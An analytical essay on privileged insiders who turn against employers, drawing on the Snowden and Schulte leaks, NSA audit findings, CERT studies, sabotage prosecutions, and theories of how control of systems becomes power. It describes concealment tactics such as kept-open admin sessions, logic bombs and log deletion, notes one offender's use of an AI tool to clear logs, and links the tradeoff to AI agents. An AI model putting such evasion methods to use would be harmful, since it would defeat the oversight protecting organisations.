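The number of documents is also uncertain. The committee says Snowden removed more than 1.5 million, not counting 374,000 blank ones. Gellman replies that senior officials could only surmise the total. Alexander, for instance, said the agency could count what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. A program that copies whole websites leaves its user with many files he has never opened, and the committee itself doubted Snowden knew everything he had. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 files, less than a tenth of one percent of the committee's total.

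Snowden has denied tricking his colleagues. Reuters had reported that between 20 and 25 of them may have given him their passwords, but he called the report "simply wrong", according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014). Euronews' *Edward Snowden defends revelations in online Q&A* (2014) quotes him as saying that he "never stole any passwords" and had not tricked "an army of co-workers". This wording does not quite contradict the committee, which says that he asked several people for their passwords, because he could have done that without stealing any or tricking a large number of people. The critical reviewer of his memoir notes that it does not mention the accusation.

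The committee has a stronger case about the timing. Snowden has said his breaking point came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, testified to Congress. By then he had been downloading files for eight months, and he had first written to the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012. It is harder to establish that he acted in revenge for the June reprimand. Snowden writes that he began searching in Hawaii to confirm suspicions he had formed in Tokyo in 2009, and in the committee's own review, a colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying the government had overreached on surveillance. The quarrel may have strengthened an intention he already had.

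Accounts differ on whether Snowden tried official channels first. He told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. He told an online audience that colleagues had reacted with anything from deep concern to horror but would not risk their jobs, according to BuzzFeed News' *9 Things We Learned About Edward Snowden During His Live Q&A*. The committee found no record of any complaint about the lawfulness of surveillance, only an April 2013 email asking the NSA's lawyers whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. Both accounts could be true if he raised his concerns only in conversation, and nobody has produced a document that shows otherwise.

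The committee argues that the law would have protected Snowden if he had complained to Congress or an inspector general. Snowden thought he could have faced a felony charge for telling Congress. The committee acknowledges that the 1998 whistleblower act for intelligence staff "does not explicitly prohibit" reprisals, which weakens its case. It relies instead on a Defense Department regulation that forbids adverse action against employees and contractors who report questionable activities. Gellman notes that *The Washington Post* had looked into the claim of legal protection and found it largely incorrect.

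### What the disclosures changed, and what he could not do

The best-known documents concerned two programmes, which Cole and McCabe (2013) named as the subjects of the leaks when they testified for the Justice Department and the FBI. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected the numbers, times and durations of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but not the conversations. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it targeted the communications of foreigners outside the United States.

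Secrecy had protected these programmes from lawsuits. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. Four months later the *Guardian* published a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now show that the government had collected its records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. Congress ended the programme the following month with the USA Freedom Act, and NBC News' *House Committee* credits Snowden's disclosures with that change. An appeals court in California also found the programme unlawful in 2020, in *United States v.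 Moalin*, but upheld the convictions.

In January 2014 an independent privacy board called the phone programme illegal and said it should end, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer. The same month President Obama limited the storage of foreigners' personal information to five years. Gellman reports that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo began to encrypt the links between their data centres after he and a colleague revealed that the NSA was breaking into them.

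Snowden did not decide these outcomes, because journalists chose which stories to publish, and judges, legislators and companies chose how to respond. He told an audience at Harvard that he had "never published anything" and had left the choice to the press, according to the Harvard Gazette. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024 despite the disclosures. The disclosures also affected matters unrelated to Americans' privacy. The committee says that most of the documents concerned military, defence and intelligence work, and that the government would eventually spend billions of dollars to limit the damage.

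Snowden also had no evident way to run the programmes himself. Shortly after the leaks, a senator asked Alexander whether Snowden could tap almost any American's calls or emails, as he had claimed. "False," Alexander replied. "I know of no way to do that." The NSA's deputy director, Chris Inglis, described the controls on the phone database at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 18 June (transcript: *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*). He said that only 20 analysts and their two managers could approve a number for a search, that the NSA logged and audited every search, and that it had approved fewer than 300 numbers.

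These officials were defending their agency, and since it could not say how many people had privileged access, it could not easily be sure what those people could do. Snowden had used other people's credentials to see documents, and an administrator of the collection systems might have used the same method to start a search, but Snowden administered servers for sharing documents. In the declassified parts of its review, the committee accused him of many things, but not of ordering surveillance through the NSA's systems. His access let him expose the programmes, but he would have needed different access, or the help of people who had it, to change or direct them.

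### The plan to replace administrators with machines

The NSA had to decide what to do about its other administrators, who numbered about 1,000. Anderson told Welna (2014), in *NSA Implementing Fix To Prevent Snowden-Like Security Breach*, that the White House asked him on 17 June 2013 whether the agency had another Snowden. Alexander was already promising Congress a two-person rule to prevent an administrator from taking data out alone.

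In August, Alexander went much further, telling a cybersecurity conference in New York that the agency was reducing its system administrators "by about 90 percent", according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes*. He said people had been transferring data and securing networks, and that machines were probably better at both. The agency said it had begun the effort before the leaks and was now speeding it up. Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* reported that Alexander gave few technical details beyond a reference to a "thin virtual cloud structure".

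The security expert Bruce Schneier did not believe that the NSA could automate 90 percent of its system administrators' work. In Schneier (2013), *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, he asked whether any administrator anywhere thought this was possible, and argued that computer systems will always need trusted people to run them. A reader pointed out that if the two-person rule made the remaining 100 administrators work in pairs, 50 pairs would be doing the work of 1,000 people.

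Some of Schneier's readers defended the idea. One noted that modern configuration tools let a single administrator manage hundreds or thousands of servers, and if many of the NSA's administrators were moving files by hand, as Snowden was, scripts could have done much of their work. Automating it would also have removed Snowden's excuse for bulk copying.

But automation also concentrates power. Another reader warned that most automation packages can run any command on the machines they manage, which would put whoever controls them in the position of the invented hospital's update staff. Cutting 900 posts would leave fewer people who might betray the agency but give each of them control over more systems. Institutions face the same tradeoff when they give such work to AI agents.

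The agency was soon confident that it had solved the problem. Anderson said that administrators were no longer anonymous on the network and that nobody could now do what Snowden had done, according to CIO's *Snowden's role provided perfect cover for NSA data theft*. iTnews' *NSA installs new system controls in wake of Snowden leaks* reports that Richard Ledgett, a senior NSA official, described 41 technical measures but added that anyone who trusts people risks betrayal.

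### What the auditors found

The measures became the Secure-the-Net campaign, and the NSA eventually settled on 40. Alexander's successor as director wanted them finished by June 2015. That month, the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress ordered an outside check, for which the Defense Department's inspector general chose the seven measures on privileged access that seemed most important. In the first half of 2016, auditors visited four sites, in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina, but none in Hawaii.

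| Measure | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | Effective | The NSA divided administrators into tiers with different levels of access |
| Count the administrators | Effective | The NSA sorted them into the tiers and removed privileges from those who did not need them |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys |
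| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partial | Some of the highest-risk administrators could still log in without it |
| Monitor privileged users automatically | Not effective | The technology did not cover all of them |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective | The number rose |

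The NSA's reform of access for privileged users, a wider group than system administrators, looked more successful on paper than it was. Before the leaks, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. In June 2013 it gave the Director of National Intelligence a figure from a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had when auditors asked for it. Between July and September 2013 it revoked privileged access for a large group of users and told them to reapply by email with a justification, but other privileged users kept their access without reapplying.

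Officials reported a reduction by comparing the number after this exercise with their unsupported first estimate. The auditors thought the new number should have been the starting point for cuts, but the total rose steadily from there until at least May 2016 as the agency approved more requests. The government has blacked out the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much it rose.

The same thing happened with data transfer agents, staff allowed to move files on removable media such as USB drives. The NSA's list of these agents had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In January 2014 the agency made everyone reapply, counted the difference between its old guess and the number of requests as a reduction, and closed the measure in March. The number of approved agents then rose throughout the next year.

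Reapplication helped by giving the NSA its first real count of privileged users and making some people explain why they needed access. More privileged users may also do less harm if each has access to less, which the new tiers were supposed to ensure. But the auditors found nothing to suggest a cut on the scale Alexander had announced, and the monitoring that might have made up for the larger number of users was incomplete.

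The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told them repeatedly that the agency had put action ahead of assessing specific risks and planning for them. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016. In some cases, officials wrote the internal report on a measure only after declaring the measure complete.

The head of the NSA's technology directorate asked the auditors to soften this passage. He wanted them to describe the agency's approach as tactical and reactionary, and to say that the urgent need to limit insider threats had left no time for strategy. He also argued that nobody could eliminate the risk entirely and that finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible. In its written response, the agency called its progress "a good news story". The auditors agreed that the approach had been reactionary but kept their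 wording.

Urgency is a good excuse for the summer of 2013, when the agency had to assume that another administrator could do the same thing the next day, but not for the three years that followed. Nor does it explain why the agency reported unfinished work as finished. Some simple protections were also slow to arrive. According to the House committee, the NSA had not completed two-stage controls for administrators by July 2014. The committee thought that three modest steps would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether: automatically flagging the misuse of wget, disabling drives on the computers of people who did not need them, and requiring a second person for every transfer to removable media.

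The public learned about the audit only in June 2017, when the Defense Department released a redacted copy in response to a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*. That December the Defense Department's inspector general finished a second audit, *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017). The government has blacked out nearly all of the audit's findings but left the recommendations partly legible. One was to identify every desktop computer on the NSA's network and work out how to monitor those with unmonitored users.

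The second audit made ten recommendations. Managers had agreed on a remedy for two, and the other eight were unresolved, meaning that managers had not agreed to them or had not proposed an adequate remedy. These counts are weak evidence of how many weaknesses the NSA later fixed, since the agency still had a month to reply. Even so, more than four years after Snowden's flight, the auditors did not think the NSA had a complete picture of the machines it was supposed to be watching.

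### A second leak, at the CIA

While the auditors were examining the NSA, CIA programmer Joshua Schulte used administrator privileges to steal the contents of one of the CIA's archives. He wrote software for the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which spies on foreign governments and terrorist groups through their computers. For a time, he was also one of the administrators of a server on which the centre's developers built their tools. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes what the prosecution proved.

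In March 2016, after disputes with another developer, the CIA moved Schulte to a different branch and took him off one of his projects. In April he used his administrator powers to restore his own privileges over the project. After the CIA noticed, managers warned him and ordered that administrator privileges move from the developers to another division.

The CIA's attempt to revoke Schulte's privileges failed because he had already secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and the session stayed open. On the evening of 20 April, after the other developers had gone home, he used it to restore his privileges. He broke into the backups and copied the centre's entire archive of hacking tools. Then he returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, began to release the material in March 2017.

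Snowden relied mostly on broad read access and a job that gave him a reason to copy files. Schulte depended on administrator powers at every stage, from regaining access to hiding the evidence, and the CIA had already identified him as a risk. Better monitoring might have caught Snowden, but the CIA did catch Schulte's first offence and still lost the archive, because it cancelled his privileges without ending a session that was already running.

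In February 2024 Schulte was sentenced to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered his possession of child sexual abuse material. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case* calls it the longest sentence for an unauthorised disclosure of defence information outside traditional spying. Snowden has never stood trial. He has lived in Russia since June 2013, when the United States revoked his passport while he was, by Gellman's account, on his way to Ecuador.

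## How often do administrators turn against their employers?

Nobody knows how often administrators turn against their employers. Childs, Snowden and Schulte became famous because they did, and systematic studies can count only offenders who were caught. The studies are more useful for learning who those offenders were and what prompted them to act.

The most detailed evidence comes from Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They looked for sabotage in critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications and government, by searching news and court databases and computer fraud cases from the Secret Service's files. They kept only cases in which a current or former employee or contractor had deliberately misused access to a computer system, mainly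 to damage the organisation or harm a particular person rather than to gain money or information.

This gave them 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002. For each one, they read investigative reports and court records and worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They also interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, but only one of the saboteurs.

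| What the researchers found about the insiders | Share |
|---|---|
| Worked in a technical job | 86 percent |
| Worked as a system administrator | 38 percent |
| Received administrator access on joining | 57 percent |
| Received other privileged access on joining | 33 percent |
| Had already left the organisation when they attacked | 59 percent |
| Still had authorised access when they attacked | 43 percent |
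| Acted after a particular event or series of events | 92 percent |
| Acted at least partly out of revenge | 84 percent |
| Had already worried somebody by their behaviour | 80 percent |

The most common trigger was losing the job (47 percent), followed by a dispute with the employer (20 percent) and a demotion or transfer (13 percent). A system administrator at a defence manufacturer, angry that his role was shrinking, moved the software that ran the company's production onto a single server and bullied a co-worker into handing over the only backup tapes. The company dismissed him for mistreating his colleagues. A logic bomb, hidden code that runs when a set condition is met, then deleted the last copy of the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

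Few cases were that serious. About six in ten organisations lost $20,000 or less, including those that lost nothing. Most attacks were also simple. In 61 percent of cases, the insider used only ordinary commands, information from other people or weak physical security.

Many of the attackers got in because their employers had not shut them out properly. In 26 percent of cases, the employer never disabled the departing insider's access. In another 31 percent, the employer disabled it but the insider found another way in. Among the 26 cases with information on shared passwords, 65 percent of employers had not changed them. One organisation disabled a dismissed administrator's account at once but forgot about his remote access and did not change the root password. He came back after hours and put the system out of action for three days.

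The warning signs are harder to use than the 80 percent figure suggests. They included lateness, arguments with co-workers and poor performance, and most workplaces have employees who show these signs but never sabotage anything. Keeney and colleagues did not study a comparison group of harmless employees, so a manager cannot use their figures to judge the risk posed by an employee who shows the signs. A more telling finding is that in 31 percent of cases somebody else, usually a co-worker, knew something of the insider's plans or activities.

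CERT kept adding cases to its collection. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) drew on 150 insider crimes, 54 of them sabotage, to model how the factors behind sabotage affect one another over time. The model helps explain how a grievance can turn into an attack. But adding cases doesn't show how often administrators turn against their employers, because the collection still contains only offenders.

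### Why the figures are not rates

In the 2005 study, 90 percent of the saboteurs were given administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. An employer would instead want to know what share of people with such access become saboteurs. That share could be tiny even if every saboteur were an administrator.

The 90 percent figure allows a rough comparison between employees with and without privileged access. If 5 percent of the staff at these workplaces had privileged access and produced 90 percent of the cases, a privileged employee was about 170 times as likely as anyone else to end up in the study. If half the staff had such access, which is conceivable at a small internet company, the ratio falls to nine. Even if administrators are as honest as other employees, the difference could arise because they have more opportunity and because the study included only people who had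 misused computer access.

The rate of betrayal is the number of betrayals divided by the person-years of privileged access, where one administrator working for one year contributes one person-year. Suppose a million Americans had privileged access throughout the seven years of the study. The 44 or so privileged saboteurs would then amount to one for every 160,000 person-years. If the researchers had found only one case in a hundred, the true rate would be one for every 1,600. The study contains no evidence that favors either rate, or that supports the assumed figure of a million.

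The number of administrators who turn against their employers is uncertain because employers often do not report attacks. Keeney and colleagues list several reasons, including too little damage to justify a prosecution, too little evidence and fear of bad publicity. Some victims also do not know who attacked them. In a 2004 survey of 500 security and law enforcement executives by the Secret Service, CERT and *CSO Magazine*, only 70 percent of respondents could say whether insiders or outsiders had committed the previous year's electronic crimes.

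The number of administrators is also poorly known. In 2013 even the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Its figure of about 1,000 administrators, one of whom was Snowden, does not show that one in a thousand turns against their employer. The NSA enters that calculation only because of Snowden, and an agency with 1,000 loyal administrators would not have made the news.

To measure the rate properly, researchers would have to choose a large group of administrators before anyone knew how they would behave, and follow them for years. The researchers would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a betrayal, and inspect a random sample of the group closely enough to catch quiet offences, such as reading a colleague's files. Employers have little reason to volunteer, since they would be showing their logs to outsiders and might not like the results. Even a low rate matters,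 because it can make a betrayal likely in an institution with many administrators.

### Why money leads in one study and revenge in another

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on a much larger collection of data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon classified only 3 percent of them as privilege misuse, compared with 7 percent in the 2025 edition and 8 percent in the 2024 edition.

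Privilege misuse's share of all breaches can fall without insiders becoming more loyal, because it falls whenever outsiders break in more often or Verizon's contributors send in more outside attacks. The number of cases fell by roughly a quarter, from 854 in the 2024 edition, according to Verizon's *Privilege Misuse*, to about 660 (3 percent of 22,000), while the share fell by more than half. The category also includes any employee who abuses legitimate access, whether or not that person is an administrator.

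The motives in Verizon's 2024 figures look quite different from those in the 2005 study. Of the privilege misuse breaches, 88 percent had a financial motive and only 6 percent involved a grudge, and some had several motives. The difference comes largely from what each group of researchers counted. Keeney and colleagues excluded insiders who mainly wanted money. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if somebody confirms that data reached an unauthorised person, which leaves out an angry employee who deletes a database without copying it. Childs's lockout would have counted as an incident but not as a breach. The two sources suggest that people who steal data usually want money and people who destroy things usually want revenge, but they cannot show which is more common among administrators.

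### Three recent prosecutions

Davis Lu had been a software developer at Eaton, a power management company, since 2007. According to the Justice Department, he began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to them. He wrote endless loops that started new threads (tasks a program runs in parallel) without ending the old ones, until the server froze. He also wrote code that deleted his co-workers' profiles.

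Davis Lu's last piece of code would lock out every user at Eaton if his name disappeared from the company's directory. He called it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", according to Security Affairs' *Former developer jailed after deploying kill-switch malware at Ohio firm*. When Eaton put him on leave and asked for his laptop on 9 September 2019, the code ran and thousands of users around the world lost access.

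Keeney and colleagues had advised employers to disable a departing employee's access immediately, but at Eaton, disabling Lu's account triggered the attack. Eaton could have prevented it only by finding the hidden code first, and the same researchers had recommended regular checks for such code. Eaton's investigators put the damage at more than $360,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer's Systems* (2025). Lu was sentenced to four years in prison, the same term as Childs.

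Nickolas Sharp was an engineer earning almost $250,000 a year at Ubiquiti, which makes wireless networking equipment. In December 2020 he secretly copied gigabytes of the company's data. According to Digital Watch's *Ubiquiti employee jailed for staging ransomware attack on own company*, he reduced how long the system kept its logs to leave less evidence, and changed session file names to make co-workers look responsible. Ubiquiti then assigned him to work on repairing the breach. While supposedly doing so, he demanded $1.9 million for the data's return.

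Sharp lied to agents during a search in which they seized several devices. Days later he contacted the journalist Brian Krebs, posing as a whistleblower, and claimed that a hacker had gained root access to Ubiquiti's cloud accounts. News stories followed, and the company's shares fell by about 20 percent, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value, according to SecurityWeek. This is the largest figure in any of the three cases, but it measures investors' reaction to a false story, not money Sharp took or the cost of the theft itself.

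Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to investigators. Prosecutors dropped the extortion count, according to Lee's *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal*. Sharp asked for no prison time, describing the attack as an "unsanctioned security drill", TechSpot reported. The judge did not accept this and sentenced him to six years in prison.

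The third case combines both motives. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor in Washington that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to fraud and computer crimes in 2015 and gone to prison. The contractor dismissed them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering Sohaib's conviction. San Francisco had also learned late that its engineer had a criminal record. In the 2005 study, 30 percent of the saboteurs had been arrested before.

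The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. The company had disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., so his attempt to log in five minutes later failed. It had overlooked Muneeb, who told his brother he was still connected. At 4:56 Muneeb blocked other users from a government database and deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many holding records of freedom of information requests and sensitive investigative files. He then copied to a USB drive about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of workplace discrimination.

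At 4:59 Muneeb had asked an AI tool how to clear the logs after deleting databases. The indictment alleges that the brothers used the tool when they did not know the commands they needed. Muneeb still had access through an open account. When a former employee has such access, their lack of technical skill offers less protection now that tools like this are available.

Muneeb had also taken about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the contractor's network, according to the indictment. He tried them on other websites and got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times. On 1 December 2025, more than nine months after his dismissal, he allegedly booked a flight with a stranger's airline miles.

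Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing firearms. He faced up to 21 years in prison, and his sentencing was first set for 9 September, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. In July the department's web page for victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, listed a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but did not specify which brother it concerned.

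Lu and Sharp both received longer prison terms than anyone in the 2005 study, in which 42 percent of those charged went to prison and the longest term was 41 months. Courts may have become harsher, but the newer cases also attracted national attention, and a researcher who collected only such cases would overestimate both the damage and the punishment. The typical insider in the older study did a few thousand dollars' worth of damage and made no news outside his own city.

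### How long the offenders kept control

None of these men controlled his employer's systems for long. Lu's code could run after he had gone, but it could do only what he had written in advance, and he could not bargain with it once he had given up his laptop. Muneeb Akhter had about an hour, and once he deleted a database, he could no longer use it or threaten to delete it. Sharp had more to bargain with because he still had the data, but his scheme depended on Ubiquiti not finding out who he was.

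The nearest parallel to Childs in the 2005 study was a lead developer who made sure he had the only copy of the source code (the human-readable form of a program) for an application his organisation relied on. After a demotion and a pay cut, he wiped the company laptop that held the code. The organisation took several months to get the code back from him and could not update the software in the meantime. He held out far longer than Childs did, but over one program rather than a city's network.

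Sabotage tends to end quickly because people notice it. In the 2005 study, victims discovered 63 percent of the attacks through some irregularity and 42 percent through a system failure, with some overlap. System logs helped identify the insider in 70 percent of cases, even though three-quarters of the insiders had tried to hide who they were or what they had done. Almost every victim then called the police.

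An administrator who read the chief executive's email every morning without breaking anything would cause no irregularity or failure. He could go on for years and might influence decisions without making a threat. Searches of news reports and court records would miss him, and Verizon would count him only if somebody confirmed what he had seen. The rarity of lasting control in these cases is therefore good evidence about administrators who attack openly, but much weaker evidence about those who do not.

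## When does control of a system become power over people?

Muneeb Akhter gained no power over anyone by deleting government databases. Terry Childs broke nothing, yet for most of a year his manager took care not to upset him. Both men could control computer systems, but only Childs had something his employer still needed and could not easily get elsewhere. In the 1960s, sociologists worked out why this difference matters, mostly with factories, hospitals and prisons in mind.

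### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objected to studies that ranked the members of a community by power. He argued that power "is a property of the social relation", so calling someone powerful means little unless one also says over whom.

Emerson defined power in terms of dependence. A depends on B more the more A wants something that B can grant or refuse, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere, counting any expense or other burden of switching. A's power over B is the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, and Emerson set it equal to B's dependence on A. Because people usually depend on each other, a relation needs two equations, P(ab) = D(ba) and P(ba) = D(ab), where P(ab) is A's power over B and D(ba) is B's dependence on A. If the two powers differ, the side with more power has an advantage equal to the difference.

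In the imaginary hospital group, three people run the login service, and a chief executive who quarrels with one of them can turn to the other two. If those two leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining administrator has the same control over the system but much more power over the chief executive, who has nobody else to turn to. That power is limited because the administrator still depends on the chief executive for a salary and a reference.

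Emerson treated power as a potential that exists even while nobody uses it, and he did not confine it to one field. Someone who depends on another person for love and respect, he wrote, might follow that person into crime. By the same reasoning, a firm that depends on an engineer for its network might give way to the engineer on unrelated matters.

The weaker side can restore the balance in four ways. An employer can learn to do without the system, find a second person who can run it, give the engineer status that he would hate to lose, or join forces with others whom the engineer needs. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its own attitudes so that giving way hurts less. This makes the relationship more comfortable but can leave it just as unequal.

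### Secretaries, mechanics and officials

Also in 1962, the sociologist David Mechanic asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates often have more power than their rank explains. He traced it to their access to people, information and "instrumentalities", roughly equipment and other resources. It also helped to have been there a long time, hold a central position, be hard to replace and be willing to use the power. An administrator has the information and the equipment almost by definition.

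The best-known example comes from the French state tobacco monopoly. According to a teaching case from Université Paris-Saclay, each workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers, hired after difficult trade tests, and each had sole charge of three machines. Nobody else could repair a machine that stopped. According to a course summary from L'Université Numérique, the production workers therefore negotiated directly with the maintenance workers, who seemed to have more power than the workshop foremen. Teaching notes from Cahier de Prépa add that the maintenance workers kept their diagnoses as secret as they could.

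In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book on French bureaucracy, Michel Crozier traced this power to the rules that governed everything else in the factories. The rules assigned jobs by seniority and prescribed how to do them. Breakdowns were among the few events that no rule could settle in advance, so whoever controlled the repair could bargain with everyone waiting for it. Crozier thought this kind of power grows as such uncertainties become rarer. The foremen had little left to decide, and he found that most were barely involved in their work, had few strong opinions and took no pride in any part of it.

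On this view, standardising work makes an organisation more dependent on a few indispensable people. But Crozier argued that experts keep their power only as long as nobody can reduce their own task to rules. A written record of changes and shared backups would have reduced much of Childs's job to rules. Childs took the memo demanding such a record as an attack, and the backups ended up in his backpack.

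Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) made Crozier's idea testable in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*. They proposed that a department gains power when it copes with uncertainty for others, when much of the organisation's work depends on it, and when others cannot easily substitute for it. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled that the team chose small breweries and packaging factories because their departments followed the same simple pattern, and that the results were clear. He suspected that the 1971 paper became popular because it drew together "the intuitively obvious" in a usable form.

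Later assessments of strategic contingencies theory were less favourable. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, found partial support for a modified version among 54 administrators at five universities. Stewart Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory was open to the same kinds of criticism as earlier models of organisations. The theory also concerns departments, so applying it to one engineer is a stretch, although Childs more or less filled the role of a department on FiberWAN by himself.

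In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described a similar imbalance in government. He wrote that a ruler, whether a monarch or a parliament, faces trained officials as an amateur faces an expert, and that officials protect their advantage with secrecy. In his account, officials can have power over rulers without a breakdown or a threat, because rulers accept advice they cannot judge. Tong accepted such advice when he let Childs switch off password recovery.

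### Three questions about leverage

These theories suggest three questions about anyone who holds control of a system: how much the owner loses while the holder denies access, how long it would take to replace the holder or rebuild the system, and whether anyone can punish the holder in the meantime. The first two measure the owner's dependence on the holder, in Emerson's sense. The third bears on the holder's dependence on the owner, since it concerns what the holder stands to lose.

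Suppose an administrator locks a hospital out of its login service and demands money. Each day without the service costs the hospital $50,000, and rebuilding it would take eight days and cost $100,000. Refusing to negotiate would therefore cost 8 × $50,000 + $100,000 = $500,000, and the hospital should reject any demand above that. If a standby administrator could restore access in an hour, the limit would fall to about $2,000. Most owners should refuse to pay anything close to the limit, because an administrator who takes the money and keeps control can ask again next month. The administrator's leverage is also limited, because someone who expects the police on the second day is unlikely to hold out until the eighth.

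The calculation works better for the power to withhold than for the power to disclose, because a threat to publish copied files could last as long as the files matter.

### Childs before, during and after his refusal

From spring 2007 until February 2008, Childs withheld the password from his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, but continued to do the work. The city lost little from day to day, and Tong believed that password recovery made Childs replaceable, so on paper Childs had little leverage. His leverage came from Tong's fear that work would slow if he offended Childs.

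That fear also made it unattractive to punish Childs, though the city had grounds to do so. The county sheriff's office had learned of his criminal record in 2005 and let him work on a project anyway. When a later police project required a background check and Childs balked, Tong and law enforcement officials agreed that Ybanez, who had passed the check, would escort him. According to the California Court of Appeal, this temporary arrangement lasted until the day the city removed Childs. For months, then, Childs worked without having passed the check while holding the network's only password, which Ybanez did not have.

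Childs hardly had to demand anything from Tong in this period. Tong gave way because of how he imagined Childs would react. Emerson thought that power becomes visible only when somebody makes an unwelcome demand, and by that standard an observer would have seen very little. Tong's hope that the project would end before the password became a problem looks like what Emerson called cost reduction, because it made the situation easier to live with but left the city just as dependent on Childs.

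In February 2008 Childs began to refuse his manager's requests outright. By then his control of the backups and his changes to password recovery had made him much harder to replace. Trial witnesses said that fewer than one in a thousand Cisco networks worldwide had needed the kind of intervention that FiberWAN did, so outside engineers had little practice with it. The possible loss also grew as more departments joined the network. Yet five months passed before anyone punished him.

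Measured by loss and replacement time, Terry Childs's leverage over San Francisco was greatest on 9 July 2008, but it did not get him what he wanted. He wanted to keep running FiberWAN, which only the city could let him do, and the city had decided to reassign him. The first penalty was mild. A letter of 10 July put him on paid leave and warned that the pay would stop if a hearing found that he had refused access. The same day, he told the police that he would not try to get into the network. This was sensible, but it reduced any fear that he would deliberately damage the network, and it left him little to bargain with except withholding what he knew.

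After Childs was arrested on 12 July, each day he withheld the passwords meant another day in jail. The city was also under pressure. The department faced more of it once the lockout became public, and the planned power cut was approaching. Childs gave up the passwords after nine days in jail.

Jail may not be the only reason Childs gave up the passwords. He testified that he wanted to hand over access in a way he could later prove, because the dispute had become public. Giving up the passwords did not get him released. Once the city had them he had nothing left to bargain with, and he was still in custody when the judge sentenced him two years later.

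### What the $300,000 estimate leaves out

An expert at the trial estimated that the city could rebuild the configurations for $300,000. If so, the city had no obvious reason to concede anything worth much more than that to Childs. But it spent $379,861 trying to regain control without a rebuild, so managers were evidently prepared to pay extra to avoid one.

The estimate leaves out the disruption. Rebuilding might have interrupted the network for days, and more than 65 departments used it. At an assumed cost of $1,000 per department per day, a three-day interruption would have added $195,000 and raised the limit to $495,000. At $10,000 per department per day, the limit would have been $2.25 million. The true cost is unknown, but anything above about $410 per department per day would have made a rebuild cost more than the $379,861. The city's caution was therefore easy to defend, even though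 its engineers never got in without Childs.

The figure also came too late to guide the managers, because the expert testified more than a year after the lockout. In July 2008 they had to guess what a rebuild would involve. A holder's leverage depends on what the owner fears at the time, and the devices in the filing cabinets had increased the managers' fears.

The roughly $1.1 million the city spent afterwards does not belong in the calculation, because giving in to Childs would have saved it only if the city had also been willing to trust him again.

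### Why so little of this becomes political influence

Childs never asked for anything outside his own working life, such as a change to a budget or a policing policy, although Emerson's theory allows for such demands. Lu wanted revenge and Sharp wanted money. Snowden did affect national policy, but by giving documents to journalists, and the NSA did not need him for anything at the time. The cases so far support the objection that technical staff seldom turn their leverage into political influence, at least openly.

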